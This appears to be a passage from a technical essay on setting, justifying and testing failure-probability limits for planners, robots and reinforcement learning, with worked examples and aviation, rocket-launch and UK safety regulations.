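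According to a result by Markowitz that Arzac uses, investors who care only about expected wealth and the probability of ruin satisfy the axioms only if they maximise E(W) + cF(s). Here W is final wealth, F(s) is the probability of ending below the survival level s, and c is a negative constant. For a planner that minimises cost, this is a fixed penalty for failure. Such a penalty gives information its normal value, but it cannot guarantee a chosen failure probability.

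A fixed limit can also select a plan that no penalty would. In Arzac's example with two assets, the available portfolios have the following values as the limit on ruin rises:

| Probability of ruin | Expected wealth |
|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.89 |
| 0.55 | 0.97 |
| 0.75 | 1.12 |

A limit of 0.6 selects the middle portfolio. A lottery with equal chances of the other two has the same probability of ruin and an expected wealth of 1.005, so for any c at least one of those two is better than the middle one. Arzac therefore advises investors to compute the solutions for all limits, discard the inefficient ones and only then choose. If returns are normally distributed and their averages are above the survival level, all the solutions are efficient.

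Bordley and Pollock (2008), in *A Decision Analytic Approach to Reliability-Based Design Optimization*, compare a design that satisfies its safety constraints with exactly the required probability with one that costs a penny more and always satisfies them. A chance-constrained program that minimises cost would yield the first design because it is cheaper. Bordley and Pollock warn that, under modern product liability law, a company can be liable if someone is injured and a negligibly more expensive design would have prevented the injury.

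In their alternative, the engineer specifies an uncertain cost target T instead of a reliability threshold, then chooses the plan most likely to satisfy every constraint and cost no more than T. If the supplier's target has an exponential distribution with mean 20, a successful plan that costs c scores e^(−c/20), and a failed plan scores 0. Preparing for low demand scores 0.904 and preparing for high demand scores 0.607. Learning the demand first raises the score to 0.934, so Blau's dilemma disappears. However, the engineer no longer sets the success probability and has to accept that of the highest-scoring plan.

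The cost target also makes the design depend on the cost of reliability. Bordley and Pollock consider a beam of fixed height and length that must be wide enough not to bend too far. With a chance constraint, the width does not depend on the material's density. But in an aircraft wing, a denser beam adds more weight and uses more fuel, so an engineer might want to add less extra width.

One could reject the axioms instead. Fishburn and LaValle, in a summary of that debate cited by Bordley and Pollock, conclude that continuity is the only axiom a person can defensibly violate. Someone might violate it by treating any chance of failure as infinitely bad, but that person should accept a 0% chance, not 5%. A 95% threshold also violates independence, so this defence does not cover it.

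A stronger defence is that the axioms describe one decision-maker's preferences, whereas a limit is often a rule that a regulator or client sets for someone else. A company can minimise its cost among the permitted plans without violating any axiom, but learning can still hurt the company if the rule then permits fewer plans. Preferences alone can have a similar effect. Iskandar cites Wakker's result that people who do not follow expected utility may prefer to avoid information.

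### When to judge the limit

Whoever sets a limit should also state when it applies and what the planner will know by then. If the limit applies only once, at the start, the planner must not solve the problem again later with the original limit. Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues (2010), in *Dynamic Consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control Problems*, call a series of problems time-consistent if the plan optimal at the start remains optimal at every later step. They show that adding a probability constraint on the final state can destroy this property, for the same reason that Bellman's principle fails.

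Adding the updated limit to the state restores consistency. *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (2022) applies this idea to managing a dam. For the supplier, the required success probability starts at 0.95, then becomes 1 if demand is low and 0 if it is high. The resulting plan is consistent but still requires nothing of the supplier when demand is high.

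Knowingly allowing a failure may be acceptable when the limit describes average service over many occasions and the failure is only an inconvenience. A delivery company, for example, might reasonably close during the few worst storms of the year. Allowing a failure is much harder to defend when the operator had a warning and someone is injured. Information can also make prevention much cheaper. It let the supplier prepare for high demand only when it was coming.

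If the limit applies after every observation, the supplier can no longer abandon customers whose demand it knows about, but it would pay up to 0.45 to avoid learning the demand. The recursive constraint similarly led the rover in the cave to give up its sensor reading. The size of the threshold also matters less as knowledge improves. Once the supplier knows the demand, each plan is certain to succeed or certain to fail, so without random choices a requirement of 10% is as strict as one of 95%.

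An engineer who applies the limit at every step should therefore make important observations part of the task, so that the planner cannot cut costs by skipping them. The supplier would then have to check the forecast before preparing, and to budget for an expected cost of 1.27 instead of 1.

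## Choosing the threshold

A planner takes the permitted failure probability as given. It cannot decide whether 0.02 is the right limit, but it can compute the cost of any other limit, and an engineer should look at those costs before choosing one. The work has four steps:

1. Compute the lowest failure probability that any policy can achieve.
2. Draw the trade-off curve and mark the points where its slope changes.
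3. Read the slope at the proposed limit as a price per failure, and ask whether anyone would pay or accept it.
4. Decide whether the limit applies to a run, an hour, a fleet or a lifetime.

### Reading the price from the curve

Suppose the parcel robot must first cross a lobby, where it falls with probability 0.01 whatever it does. Then it reaches the two crossings from the earlier example. Crossing A saves 10 and adds 0.05 to the failure probability, while crossing B saves 6 and adds 0.02. With detours around both, a delivery costs 30. The robot can also refuse a job, which costs nothing but counts as a failure. For simplicity, we add the risks of the lobby and the crossings.

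The lowest achievable failure probability is 0.01, so no policy can meet a stricter limit. A planner can find the rest of the curve with the weighted sums of Forejt and colleagues, starting from its two ends. The safest policy fails with probability 0.01 at a cost of 30, and the lowest-cost policy refuses every job, so it fails with probability 1 at a cost of 0. Along the line between these points, cost falls by 30 / 0.99 ≈ 30.3 per unit of failure probability, and the planner uses this slope as the penalty for a failure. The best policy under that penalty uses both crossings and refuses nothing. It fails with probability 0.08 at a cost of 14, which is a new point below the line. The planner then repeats the calculation between each pair of neighbouring points until no policy lies below any of the lines.

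| Limit | Lowest cost | Saving per unit of further risk | Source of the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 30 | 300 | Crossing B |
| 0.03 | 24 | 200 | Crossing A |
| 0.08 | 14 | 15 | Refusing jobs |

With a limit of 0.05, the policy accepts one more failure, on average, for every 200 units of cost it saves. If costs are in pounds and a fall destroys a robot worth £5,000, each extra failure loses far more than it saves, and the limit should be 0.01. If a fall costs £250, the limit should be 0.03, because crossing B saves more than its falls cost and crossing A saves less. A limit above 0.08 would only allow the robot to refuse work.

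The engineer should ask the people who bear the failures, as well as those who keep the savings, whether the trade-off between the two is acceptable. In the Mars landing example, this question would have shown that the planner gave less weight to losing a lander than to driving one kilometre.

If every failure has the same fixed value, some corner of the curve is always an optimal limit. A limit of 0.05 lies between two corners, so under this assumption it is optimal only if a failure is worth exactly 200. A limit at a corner also has the advantage that a deterministic policy can meet it exactly.

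A planner restricted to deterministic policies needs more care because its best policy may lie above the curve, like the middle portfolio in Arzac's example. The planner can't find such a policy with any penalty.

### Fixing the unit

A limit of 0.01 sounds strict, but it may apply to a task that the robot repeats every day. Over 100 independent runs, the probability of at least one failure is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

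To keep that probability within 0.01, each run would need a limit of about 0.0001.

The 63% figure holds only if the runs are independent. If all failures had a single cause, such as an error in a map that every robot uses, there could be a 1% chance that all 100 runs fail and a 99% chance that none do. The expected number of failures is 1 in both cases. An operator can therefore limit the expected total without knowing how failures are related, but needs to know this if it could not survive 100 failures at once.

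Limits per hour have a different weakness. If a drone's landing fails with probability 0.001 and the rest of its flight is safe, its failure probability is 0.001 per hour for a one-hour flight and 0.0005 per hour for a two-hour flight. The drone could therefore meet an hourly limit by circling before it lands. An hourly limit suits risks that build up with time, such as engine failure, while a limit per run suits risks that occur once, such as landing.

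### The thresholds for Spirit and Opportunity

Engineers used the 91% and 96% thresholds for the two Mars rovers to help decide whether to correct a spacecraft's course. The thresholds applied to the probability of landing within the system's specifications, which was one of several factors in that decision, according to *Mars Exploration Rovers Landing Dispersion Analysis* by Knocke, Wawrzyniak and colleagues. A probability at or above the threshold gave no reason for a correction. A peer review that also considered the landing sites approved both thresholds in March 2003.

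The paper does not derive the thresholds, but they probably differ because of the terrain. Spirit's site, Gusev crater, had more hazards, and they were closer together. By the final estimates, even the safest terrain there gave a success probability of only 97.6%, compared with 99.3% at Opportunity's site. The lowest achievable failure probabilities were about 2.4% and 0.7%, while the thresholds permitted 9% and 4%. The estimates had an uncertainty of about two percentage points. They also assumed that the hardware and software worked as designed, so the full risk of losing a rover was higher.

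Neither mission used up its permitted failure probability. Spirit's last correction raised its probability of success from between 38% and 47% to 97%, and Opportunity ended at 99%. JPL's *Mars Exploration Rover Spirit Mission Status* (2004) reports that managers skipped Spirit's two remaining optional corrections because it was so close to its target. Engineers used the threshold to decide when to consider a correction, but once they made one, they aimed for a good landing point. A planner that minimises cost under the same threshold would choose the lowest-cost point that still reached 91%.

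### One in a billion per flight hour

For airliner certification, the US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives current numerical targets that are stricter for more serious failures. A catastrophic failure condition, which would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, should have an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. The target is 10⁻⁷ for hazardous conditions, which may kill or seriously injure a few people, and 10⁻⁵ for major ones, which may cause injuries. A single chance constraint, by contrast, treats all failures alike.

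The figure of 10⁻⁹ goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators estimated that there was about one severe accident per million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused roughly 10% of them. They concluded that all systems together should cause fewer than one such accident per 10 million hours. JAR-25's *AMJ 25.1309*, an older European text, explains that nobody can tell whether a design meets such a total before analysing all the systems. The British regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹.

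An equal split is probably not the cheapest allocation because it ignores the cost of reducing each risk, but it lets engineers check each condition separately. Two of the three inputs, the 10% and the 100 conditions, are rough assumptions. The FAA has kept the resulting values because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. It does not treat them as goals for the accident rate, and it may accept a calculated probability up to three times the target.

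Besides meeting the numerical limit, the design must ensure that no single failure causes a catastrophe, and manufacturers must eliminate significant hidden failures "to the extent practical". Two further limits apply when a catastrophe needs two failures and one of them can stay hidden for more than one flight. The probability that the hidden failure is present must be at most 1/1,000. If it is present, the remaining probability of a catastrophe must be on the order of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour or less. In one of the FAA's examples, two failures have a combined probability of only 10⁻⁹, but the design does not comply because the hidden failure is present with probability 0.004.

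These two rules limit execution risk. Without them, a few aircraft could fly for months one failure away from a crash while the average risk over all flights stayed within the target.

### Casualties from rocket launches

As of August 2026, *Safety criteria* in the US electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) permits at most 10⁻⁴ expected casualties among the public per launch, and at most a 10⁻⁶ probability that any one member of the public becomes a casualty. Separate limits of the same size apply to reentry from orbit.

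The collective limit accounts for how many people a failure would hurt. A one-in-a-million chance of 100 casualties uses the whole limit, and so does a one-in-10,000 chance of one casualty. The individual limit prevents an operator from concentrating the permitted risk on one house near the launch site.

The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) explains that the collective limit originally came from the US Air Force, which permitted 30 × 10⁻⁶ expected casualties for each of three hazards: debris, toxic gas and blast. In 2010, after more than 5,000 launches, the Air Force decided that it could allow 100 × 10⁻⁶ for all three together without harming public safety. The FAA made the same change in 2016.

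The new total is slightly higher than the old one of 90 × 10⁻⁶, but operators can now choose how to divide it among the hazards. A launch with 80 × 10⁻⁶ from debris and nothing from the other two hazards would have broken the old rule but meets the new one. The FAA also expressed the limit to one significant figure because the calculations are uncertain, so a result of 149 × 10⁻⁶ rounds down to the limit and passes. A planner that minimises cost would treat 149 × 10⁻⁶ as its limit and take almost 50% more risk than the rule seems to allow. The FAA estimated that industry and government would save between $8.3 million and $16.7 million because operators would need fewer waivers.

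The FAA left the individual limit unchanged because it found too little evidence for relaxing it. It pointed out that no casualties would be expected after a few thousand launches at a one-in-a-million risk to each person. The same reasoning weakens the case for the collective limit. Even if 5,000 launches had each used the full 30 × 10⁻⁶ for one hazard, the expected number of casualties from that hazard would have been 0.15. A record without casualties is therefore compatible with the old limit, the new one and a much looser one.

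The choice of unit matters more as launches become more frequent. According to AVweb's *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules*, the FAA expects 10,000 licensed launches and reentries a year by 2035. If the limit stays at 10⁻⁴ expected casualties for each, the rule would permit one expected casualty a year. The FAA's proposals of November 2026 mainly concern when operators must abort a flight. According to *Cleared For Takeoff* (2026), a law firm's summary, further changes are expected as part of a major overhaul planned for 2027.

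The choice of threshold also depends on what counts as a run. An orbital mission has separate limits for launch and reentry, since the operator decides separately whether to bring the vehicle down. A suborbital flight has a single limit from liftoff to landing, because the vehicle comes down without a separate decision. SpaceX's Starship has flown just short of orbit, on paths that count as suborbital. The FAA's *Waiver of Launch Collective Risk Limit for a Near-Orbital Trajectory* concerns the company's request to exceed the limit of 10⁻⁴ on such flights.

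### The duty to go below the limit

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) uses two boundaries for risk. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), it treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as unacceptable in all but exceptional cases. A yearly risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between these boundaries, a risk is tolerable only if the operator has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable.

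The HSE justifies the lower boundary by comparing it with the yearly risk of death in everyday life, which is about 1 in 100 averaged over a lifetime. The upper boundary is stricter for the public because others impose the risk on them. Because these are yearly risks to one person, an engineer has to convert them to risks per run before giving them to a planner. If someone passes the parcel robot on 250 runs a year, a yearly risk of 1 in a million allows a risk of death of 4 × 10⁻⁹ per run.

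In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the English Court of Appeal held that "reasonably practicable" allows an employer to omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. In 2001, the HSE valued a prevented death at about £1 million. At that value, lowering the probability of a death by 0.01 is worth £10,000. A precaution that does this for £20,000 would fail an ordinary cost–benefit test, but if "grossly" means a factor of three, the employer must adopt it because it costs only twice its benefit.

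Regulators have several reasons to add such a duty. A single limit has to be achievable for a whole industry, including its most difficult sites, and many operators could therefore go below it at little cost. Without the duty, an operator that minimises cost has no reason to do so, and may accept a serious risk to save a penny, as in Bordley and Pollock's design example. The people at risk are often not those who keep the savings. Calculated probabilities are also uncertain, so an operator whose calculated risk is exactly at the limit may actually be above it.

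US launch rules contain a mild version of the duty. If an operator relies on aborting flights to control risk, and the vehicle can no longer achieve a useful mission, the operator must not let continued flight increase the risk in uncontrolled areas. This applies even if the launch is well within its risk limit, because the extra risk would gain nothing.

### Combining a limit with a price

The duty translates into a small change to the planning problem:

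minimise E[cost] + v P(fail) over all policies, subject to P(fail) ≤ Δ.

Suppose each failed run incurs a penalty v. The policy takes a risk only if it saves at least v per unit of failure probability, and it takes no more risk once its failure probability reaches Δ, even if more risk would reduce cost further. If λ is the marginal saving per unit of failure probability at Δ without the penalty, the policy's threshold with the penalty is the larger of v and λ.

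The computation hardly changes. In the linear program, the cost of each action increases by v times the probability that the action leads directly to a dead end. In the search for a penalty, the planner starts at v instead of 0. If the policy for v meets the limit, the planner returns that policy. Otherwise, it raises the penalty as before.

The table shows the result for the robot with the lobby and two crossings when the limit is 0.05. The costs exclude the charge.

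| Charge v | Failure probability without the limit | Failure probability with the limit | Cost with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 20 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 20 |
| 250 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 24 |
| 400 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 30 |

With a charge of 250, the robot leaves 0.02 of its risk budget unused, because crossing A saves only 200 per unit of risk. With a charge of 100, it would use crossing A every time if the limit allowed it.

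For a duty based on gross disproportion, v is the harm of one failure multiplied by the required factor. If a fall does 125 worth of harm and the factor is 2, then v = 250. The robot may use crossing B, but it must take the detour around A, even though the savings from crossing A exceed the harm.

A failure penalty and a limit on failure probability also work well together, because the limit caps the jumps in failure probability that a penalty alone can cause, and the penalty stops the policy from using up the permitted failure probability for tiny reductions in cost. The goal-reward formula of Roche, Chanel and Watanabe also penalises failure, but it sets the penalty to guarantee a success probability rather than to reflect the harm.

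### A limit that rises with the reward

Ayton and Williams let the permitted failure probability depend on what the mission achieves. Their planner, Vulcan, maximises the expected reward R subject to

P(fail) ≤ Δ(R),

where Δ is now a function that never falls as R increases and whose slope never increases. Their example is an underwater vehicle that collects samples in the ocean of Europa, one of Jupiter's moons. With a low fixed limit, the vehicle stays far from obstacles even if the best samples are beside them. With a high fixed limit, it goes close to obstacles for samples that are only slightly better. The authors argue that mission designers accept more risk for more reward, but that this tolerance grows more slowly once the reward is already high. The interval risk bound for trucks also rises, but with time instead of reward.

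The shape of Δ also makes the planning method work. For each sequence of actions and outcomes without a failure, Vulcan calculates the probability q that at least one of those actions would have caused a failure. It then requires

q / (1 − q) ≤ Δ(f),

where f is the expected reward of the actions in the sequence. The left-hand side, averaged over all sequences and counted as zero for failed ones, is exactly the policy's failure probability. Because the slope of Δ never increases, the average of Δ(f) is at most Δ applied to the average of f, and that average is R. The whole policy therefore meets its limit if every sequence does.

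A limit that rises with reward does not ensure that each additional risk is worthwhile. Suppose Δ(R) = 0.005R, and the vehicle can choose between an expected reward of 10 with a failure probability of 0.01 and an expected reward of 10.1 with a failure probability of 0.04. The second option meets Vulcan's condition, since 0.04 / 0.96 ≈ 0.042 is below 0.005 × 10.1 ≈ 0.051, and Vulcan chooses it because its reward is higher. The vehicle quadruples its risk for 1% more reward. The reward from safe samples raises the limit enough to permit a large risk for a poor sample. A penalty of more than 3.4 per failure would prevent this, because the extra reward is 0.1 and the extra risk is 0.03.

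### Relaxing a limit that costs too much

An engineer can also set the limit according to how much it raises the cost. Let C*(Δ) be the lowest cost under the limit Δ, and let h(Δ) be a penalty for permitting that much risk. The planner chooses the Δ that minimises C*(Δ) + h(Δ). Where both curves are smooth, the rate at which C* falls as Δ increases equals the slope of h at this point. *Resilient Constrained Learning* (Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon, 2023) uses this principle to relax the requirements on machine-learning models.

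If h is a straight line, this is the same as a fixed charge per failure. If h gets steeper as Δ grows, each additional unit of risk needs a larger saving to justify it. For the robot with two crossings, let h(Δ) = 2,500Δ², which has a slope of 5,000Δ. Crossing A saves 200 per unit of risk, and the slope reaches 200 at Δ = 0.04, so the limit is 0.04.

Suppose the detour around A becomes more expensive, so that the crossing saves 15 instead of 10. The saving per unit of risk rises to 300, and the limit loosens to 0.06. People near the crossing face more risk because the detour costs more. A fixed limit would have prevented this increase in risk. An operator who reports the costs could also obtain a looser limit by exaggerating them. Adaptive limits therefore suit an engineer who is still exploring a design better than a regulator who has to rely on the operator's figures.

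### Defending the number

Thresholds can be arbitrary. The airliner target is based on an assumed 100 failure conditions, and the launch limit was originally taken from the Air Force. But a price for failure, which Ono and colleagues regard as arbitrary, also has to be justified. The repair bill is a reasonable price for a broken robot. For an injury, economists often estimate a price from what people pay for small reductions in risk, which depends partly on what they can afford.

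Choosing a threshold does not avoid this problem, because any threshold that raises the cost implies a charge for failure. Publishing both the threshold and the charge lets people object to either. They may not need to agree on an exact charge, since the robot with two crossings follows the same policy for every charge between 200 and 300. Someone who would charge 210 for a fall and someone who would charge 290 would both have the robot use crossing B and avoid crossing A. Their disagreement would matter only if one of them chose a charge below 200 or above 300.

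## Testing whether the real failure rate stays within the limit

A policy that uses all of its permitted failure probability in the model exceeds the limit if the real hazards are even slightly worse than the modelled ones. Optimisation makes this likely because it steers the policy towards hazards whose risk the model understates.

### Why the optimiser finds understated risks

Suppose the parcel robot has ten short routes instead of one, as well as the safe long route. Each short route costs 10 and has a true failure probability of 0.05. An engineer estimates each probability from a few trials. Each estimate is equally likely to be 0.03, 0.05 or 0.07, independently of the others, so the estimates are right on average. The limit is 0.02.

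The short routes differ only in their estimated risks, so the planner picks the one with the lowest estimate and takes it as often as the limit seems to allow. If that estimate is 0.03, the robot takes the route in 0.02 / 0.03 = 2/3 of its runs and actually fails with probability 2/3 × 0.05 = 0.033. With ten routes, the probability that at least one has an estimate of 0.03 is 1 − (2/3)¹⁰, or about 0.98.

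| Short routes to choose from | Average true failure probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0225 |
| 2 | 0.0268 |
| 10 | 0.0331 |

Even with a single route, the failure rate exceeds the limit on average. This is because underestimating the route's failure probability raises the robot's use of it from 40% to 67% of runs, while overestimating it by the same amount lowers its use only to 29%.

The same thing happens when an engineer chooses between learned policies. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformal Policy Control* that picking the most ambitious policy that still looks safe favours policies whose risk has been underestimated.

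More data reduces how far the failure probability exceeds the limit, but not how often it does. In an example from Lefkopoulos and Kamgarpour, a planner looks for the smallest number that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probability at most ε. It estimates the mean from samples, and whenever the estimate is too low, the solution breaks the limit. This happens half the time, however many samples there are. With ε = 0.01, a known standard deviation and 25 samples, an underestimate of one standard error raises the failure probability to about 0.017. With 2,500 samples, the same underestimate in standard errors raises the probability to only 0.0105.

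### When the robot misreads its situation

A temporal-logic planner also relies on information about which propositions are true in each state. This information is always correct in the model, but a real robot has to work out from its sensors whether it has reached the right door.

Suppose the robot's policy fails with probability 0.02 in the model, and in 1% of the remaining runs the robot mistakes another door for the right one and leaves the parcel there. The true failure probability is then 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0298, almost 50% above the limit of 0.02.

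Optimisation can make these errors more frequent too. If a camera misses a stairwell in poor light, the map shows a dark crossing as risk-free, and the cost-minimising policy will use that crossing as often as possible. A test that relies on the same camera may also record a parcel left at the wrong door as a success. Testers therefore need an independent check, such as asking recipients whether their parcels arrived.

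### What a test can show

The most direct check is to run the finished policy many times and count the failures. If its true failure rate is q and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in m runs is (1 − q)ᵐ. For q = 0.01 and m = 299, this is 0.0495, so a tester who sees no failures in 299 runs can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01. 298 runs would be too few, because the probability would be just over 0.05.

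The 95% confidence level means that a policy whose failure rate is 0.01 or higher passes the test at most 5% of the time. A policy that passes isn't necessarily 95% likely to be safe, because that probability also depends on the failure rates of the policies being tested.

A tester can also allow a few failures in a longer test. A test that allows r failures in m runs is valid at the 95% level if

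Σ C(m, i) 0.01ⁱ (0.99)ᵐ⁻ⁱ ≤ 0.05, summing over i from 0 to r,

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of m. The table gives the shortest valid tests and the probability that policies with different true rates pass them.

| Runs | Failures allowed | True rate 0.01 | True rate 0.005 | True rate 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 473 | 1 | 5% | 32% | 92% |
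| 628 | 2 | 5% | 39% | 97% |

Longer tests make policies with failure rates below 0.01 more likely to pass, but they don't help a policy whose rate is exactly 0.01. By definition, a valid 95% test of "below 0.01" passes such a policy at most 5% of the time. If an engineer gives the planner a limit of 0.01, the resulting policy will therefore almost always fail the test, even if the model is perfect. With a design limit of 0.001, the policy passes the 473-run test 92% of the time.

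Strict limits quickly become impractical to test. Claiming a failure rate below one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure. Even testing a limit of 0.01 takes more runs than many robotics experiments include. In *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025) trained a robot arm to reach three goals in a storage cabinet without touching the walls or the table. It succeeded in all 16 simulated runs, which supports only the claim that its failure rate is below 17%.

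Repeated testing reintroduces the selection problem. If an engineer tests ten policies, each with a true failure rate of 0.01, at least one passes the 299-run test with probability 0.40. The engineer should choose the policy and the number of runs before testing, and use new runs for the test.

*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes falsification, a search for conditions under which the system violates its formula. This is a useful addition to ordinary runs because it may find a fault that 299 of them would miss. But the search is designed to cause failures, so the share of its runs that fail does not measure the failure rate in normal use. A search that finds no failures also does not prove that the policy is safe.

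### Building in a margin

A robust MDP is one way to build in a margin. It replaces each uncertain transition probability with a set of possible values, and the policy must meet the limit for every model in the set. In the example with ten short routes, suppose the planner adds 0.02, the largest possible error, to each estimate. An estimate of 0.03 becomes 0.05, so the robot takes that route in 40% of runs and fails with probability 0.02. The planner still selects the route whose risk is most underestimated, but the margin covers the error and the failure rate stays within the limit.

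The sets must all be correct at the same time. If each of ten independent upper bounds holds with probability 0.95, there is a 0.40 probability that at least one is too low, and the planner is likely to choose a route whose bound is too low. To keep the probability of any bound being too low within 0.05, each bound should hold with probability 0.995.

Robust planning can also be too cautious. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) uses a method that bounds how often a policy takes each action in each state. The method finds the worst transition probabilities separately for each state and action, then combines the results. There may be no single model with all of these worst-case probabilities, so the bound can greatly exceed the true risk.

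Finite-sample bounds set the margin according to the amount of data. Lefkopoulos and Kamgarpour bound the errors in their estimated means and variances and tighten the constraint to allow for them. In the example with 25 samples and a known standard deviation σ, adding 0.33σ to the solution reduces the probability that the real failure rate exceeds the limit from 50% to 5%. If the estimated mean happens to be exact, the margin lowers the failure probability from 0.01 to about 0.004. This calculation assumes a normal distribution.

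Conformal methods work for any distribution, provided that past and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Calafiore shows that if the safety margin is the largest of m past prediction errors, a new error exceeds it with average probability 1 / (m + 1), which is 0.01 for 99 past errors. But this average covers all the samples the engineer might have drawn. For a particular sample of 99, the true rate is above 0.01 with probability 0.99⁹⁹, or about 0.37. Reducing this probability to 5% takes 299 past errors, as in the test.

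Prinster and colleagues apply the idea to choosing a policy. They start with a policy known to be within the limit and an optimised policy whose risk is unknown. A number β controls how far the agent may move from the first towards the second:

1. Give each action its probability under the optimised policy, but at most β times its probability under the safe one, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
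2. Estimate the risk for this β by reweighting the safe policy's past results, and add a term that counts the next result as a failure.
3. Start with a very small β and raise it until the estimate first exceeds the limit, then keep the last β that was acceptable.

Because the search begins at the safe end and stops at the first apparent violation, it cannot skip a dangerous range to reach a β whose risk merely looks low. For failures, the guarantee is that the average failure probability is at most

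Δ + max(Δ, 1 − Δ) s,

where s is the average relative change in β when one data point is replaced. For a strict limit the second term matters. With Δ = 0.02 and s = 0.01, the bound is 0.0298. The proof also assumes exact weights, which the method has to approximate in practice.

In three tasks where the agent chose which data to learn from, the method kept violations within a limit of 0.2. In another task, which imitated problems in protein design, a small language model designed sequences. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals soon became infeasible. Limits above 0.6 slightly improved the results, probably because the model wasted fewer trials. An engineer would set a much stricter limit than any of these for a robot on a staircase.

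The simplest remedy is to set a lower design limit and reserve the rest of the permitted probability for errors outside the plan. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) subtracts an allowance for each estimated quantity in its safety constraint. If the limit is 0.05 and four such quantities each need an allowance of 0.01, 0.01 remains for the design. The paper's method kept violations below the specified rate. For the parcel robot with one short route, reserving 0.01 for mistaken doors leaves a design limit of 0.01 and raises the expected cost from 16 to 18.

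How well a reserve works depends on the estimate used to set it. Robust sets make better use of data when engineers have measured individual hazards, and the conformal method suits a team with a trusted policy and good records of its use. Errors that nobody has measured still need a reserve. In every case, engineers should test the finished policy on new runs.

### Training with a changing penalty

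In reinforcement learning, the agent does not know the transition probabilities and learns from its own runs. Designers can still limit failure by giving each failed run a cost of 1 and limiting the average, as Geibel and Wysotzki did in 2005. A common method, primal-dual training, alternates between two updates. The first improves the policy for the current penalty λ on failure. The second adjusts the penalty:

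λ ← max(0, λ + η (r − Δ)),

where r is the policy's measured failure rate and η is a step size. The penalty rises when the policy fails too often and falls when it fails less often than permitted.

This is the same search for the penalty λ as before, but the policy's failure probability can keep moving above and below the limit without settling on it. The parcel robot with one short route switches routes at a penalty of 200, so λ rises by 0.03η per round when it is below 200 and falls by 0.02η per round when it is above. Over many rounds, the robot takes the short route 40% of the time. Its average failure probability is then 0.02, which equals the limit, but the policy in any single round has a different failure probability.

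Someone who deploys the last policy may therefore get one that fails with probability 0.05. Choosing at random among the policies from many rounds brings the failure probability back to the average. The swings can be larger with neural networks, because the policy changes gradually and the penalty keeps rising in the meantime.

In *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation*, Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2023) lower the limit used in the penalty update by a margin that shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of episodes. The expected total violation then stays below a constant, however long training lasts. But safe episodes can offset unsafe ones in this total, and the margin in their proof is very large. For a model with 20 states, 4 actions and episodes of 10 steps, the margin falls below a failure limit of 0.02 only after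 about 100 billion episodes. Until then, the lowered limit is negative and no policy can meet it.

### Why rare failures give little signal

Suppose an agent updates its policy after every batch of 500 runs. If each run fails with probability 0.02, a batch contains 10 failures on average, and the standard error of the measured failure rate is about 31% of the true rate. If each run fails with probability 0.001, 61% of batches contain no failures. The agent learns nothing from those batches about which actions to avoid, and the penalty falls because the measured failure rate is zero.

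*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) shows that when a failure probability p is estimated from N runs, the relative variance of the estimate is proportional to 1/(pN). If failures are 20 times rarer, estimating their probability with the same relative precision therefore takes 20 times as many runs.

Their method, Canary, avoids counting failures when a failure means that an accumulated cost C, such as energy use, exceeds a limit ℓ. Successful runs also use energy, so they show how close the policy is to the limit. Canary estimates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of C and applies Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution:

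P(C ≥ ℓ) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (ℓ − μ)²), for μ < ℓ.

To guarantee a failure probability of at most 0.02, the mean must be at least 7σ below the limit. For a normal distribution, about 2σ would be enough.

They tested five methods on three simulated tasks with a permitted failure probability of 0.02. A four-legged robot had to run fast on a limited battery, a second robot had to reach a target while avoiding hazards, and an agent had to cross a small frozen lake without stepping on too many icy tiles. They trained each method 30 times per task. Each cell in the table below gives the average failure probability over the second half of training and, in brackets, the share of runs whose average was within the limit.

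| Method | Battery | Hazards | Ice |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 0.694 (0%) | 0.512 (0%) | 0.308 (0%) |
| CPO, counts failures | 0.030 (0%) | 0.060 (0%) | 0.041 (7%) |
| CPPO, limits the average of the worst runs | 0.048 (3%) | 0.045 (47%) | 0.354 (0%) |
| CVaR-CPO, limits the average of the worst runs | 0.038 (0%) | 0.015 (87%) | 0.020 (53%) |
| Canary, uses mean and variance | 0.002 (100%) | 0.011 (87%) | 0.016 (87%) |

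The method that counts failures exceeded the limit on all three tasks. On the hazard task, its failure probability had a standard deviation of 0.031 during training, which is larger than the limit itself. Canary was the most reliable method overall, but its conservative policies lowered performance. On the battery task, it earned a reward of 81, compared with 203 for CPO, which exceeded the limit.

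Cantelli's inequality does not certify all of these results. On the battery and hazard tasks, every Canary policy broke the inequality's stricter condition, yet most met the actual limit. Assuming a normal distribution would have been much worse, because on the battery task it gave a failure probability of around one in a billion, about two million times lower than the measured one.

### Limits that hold during learning

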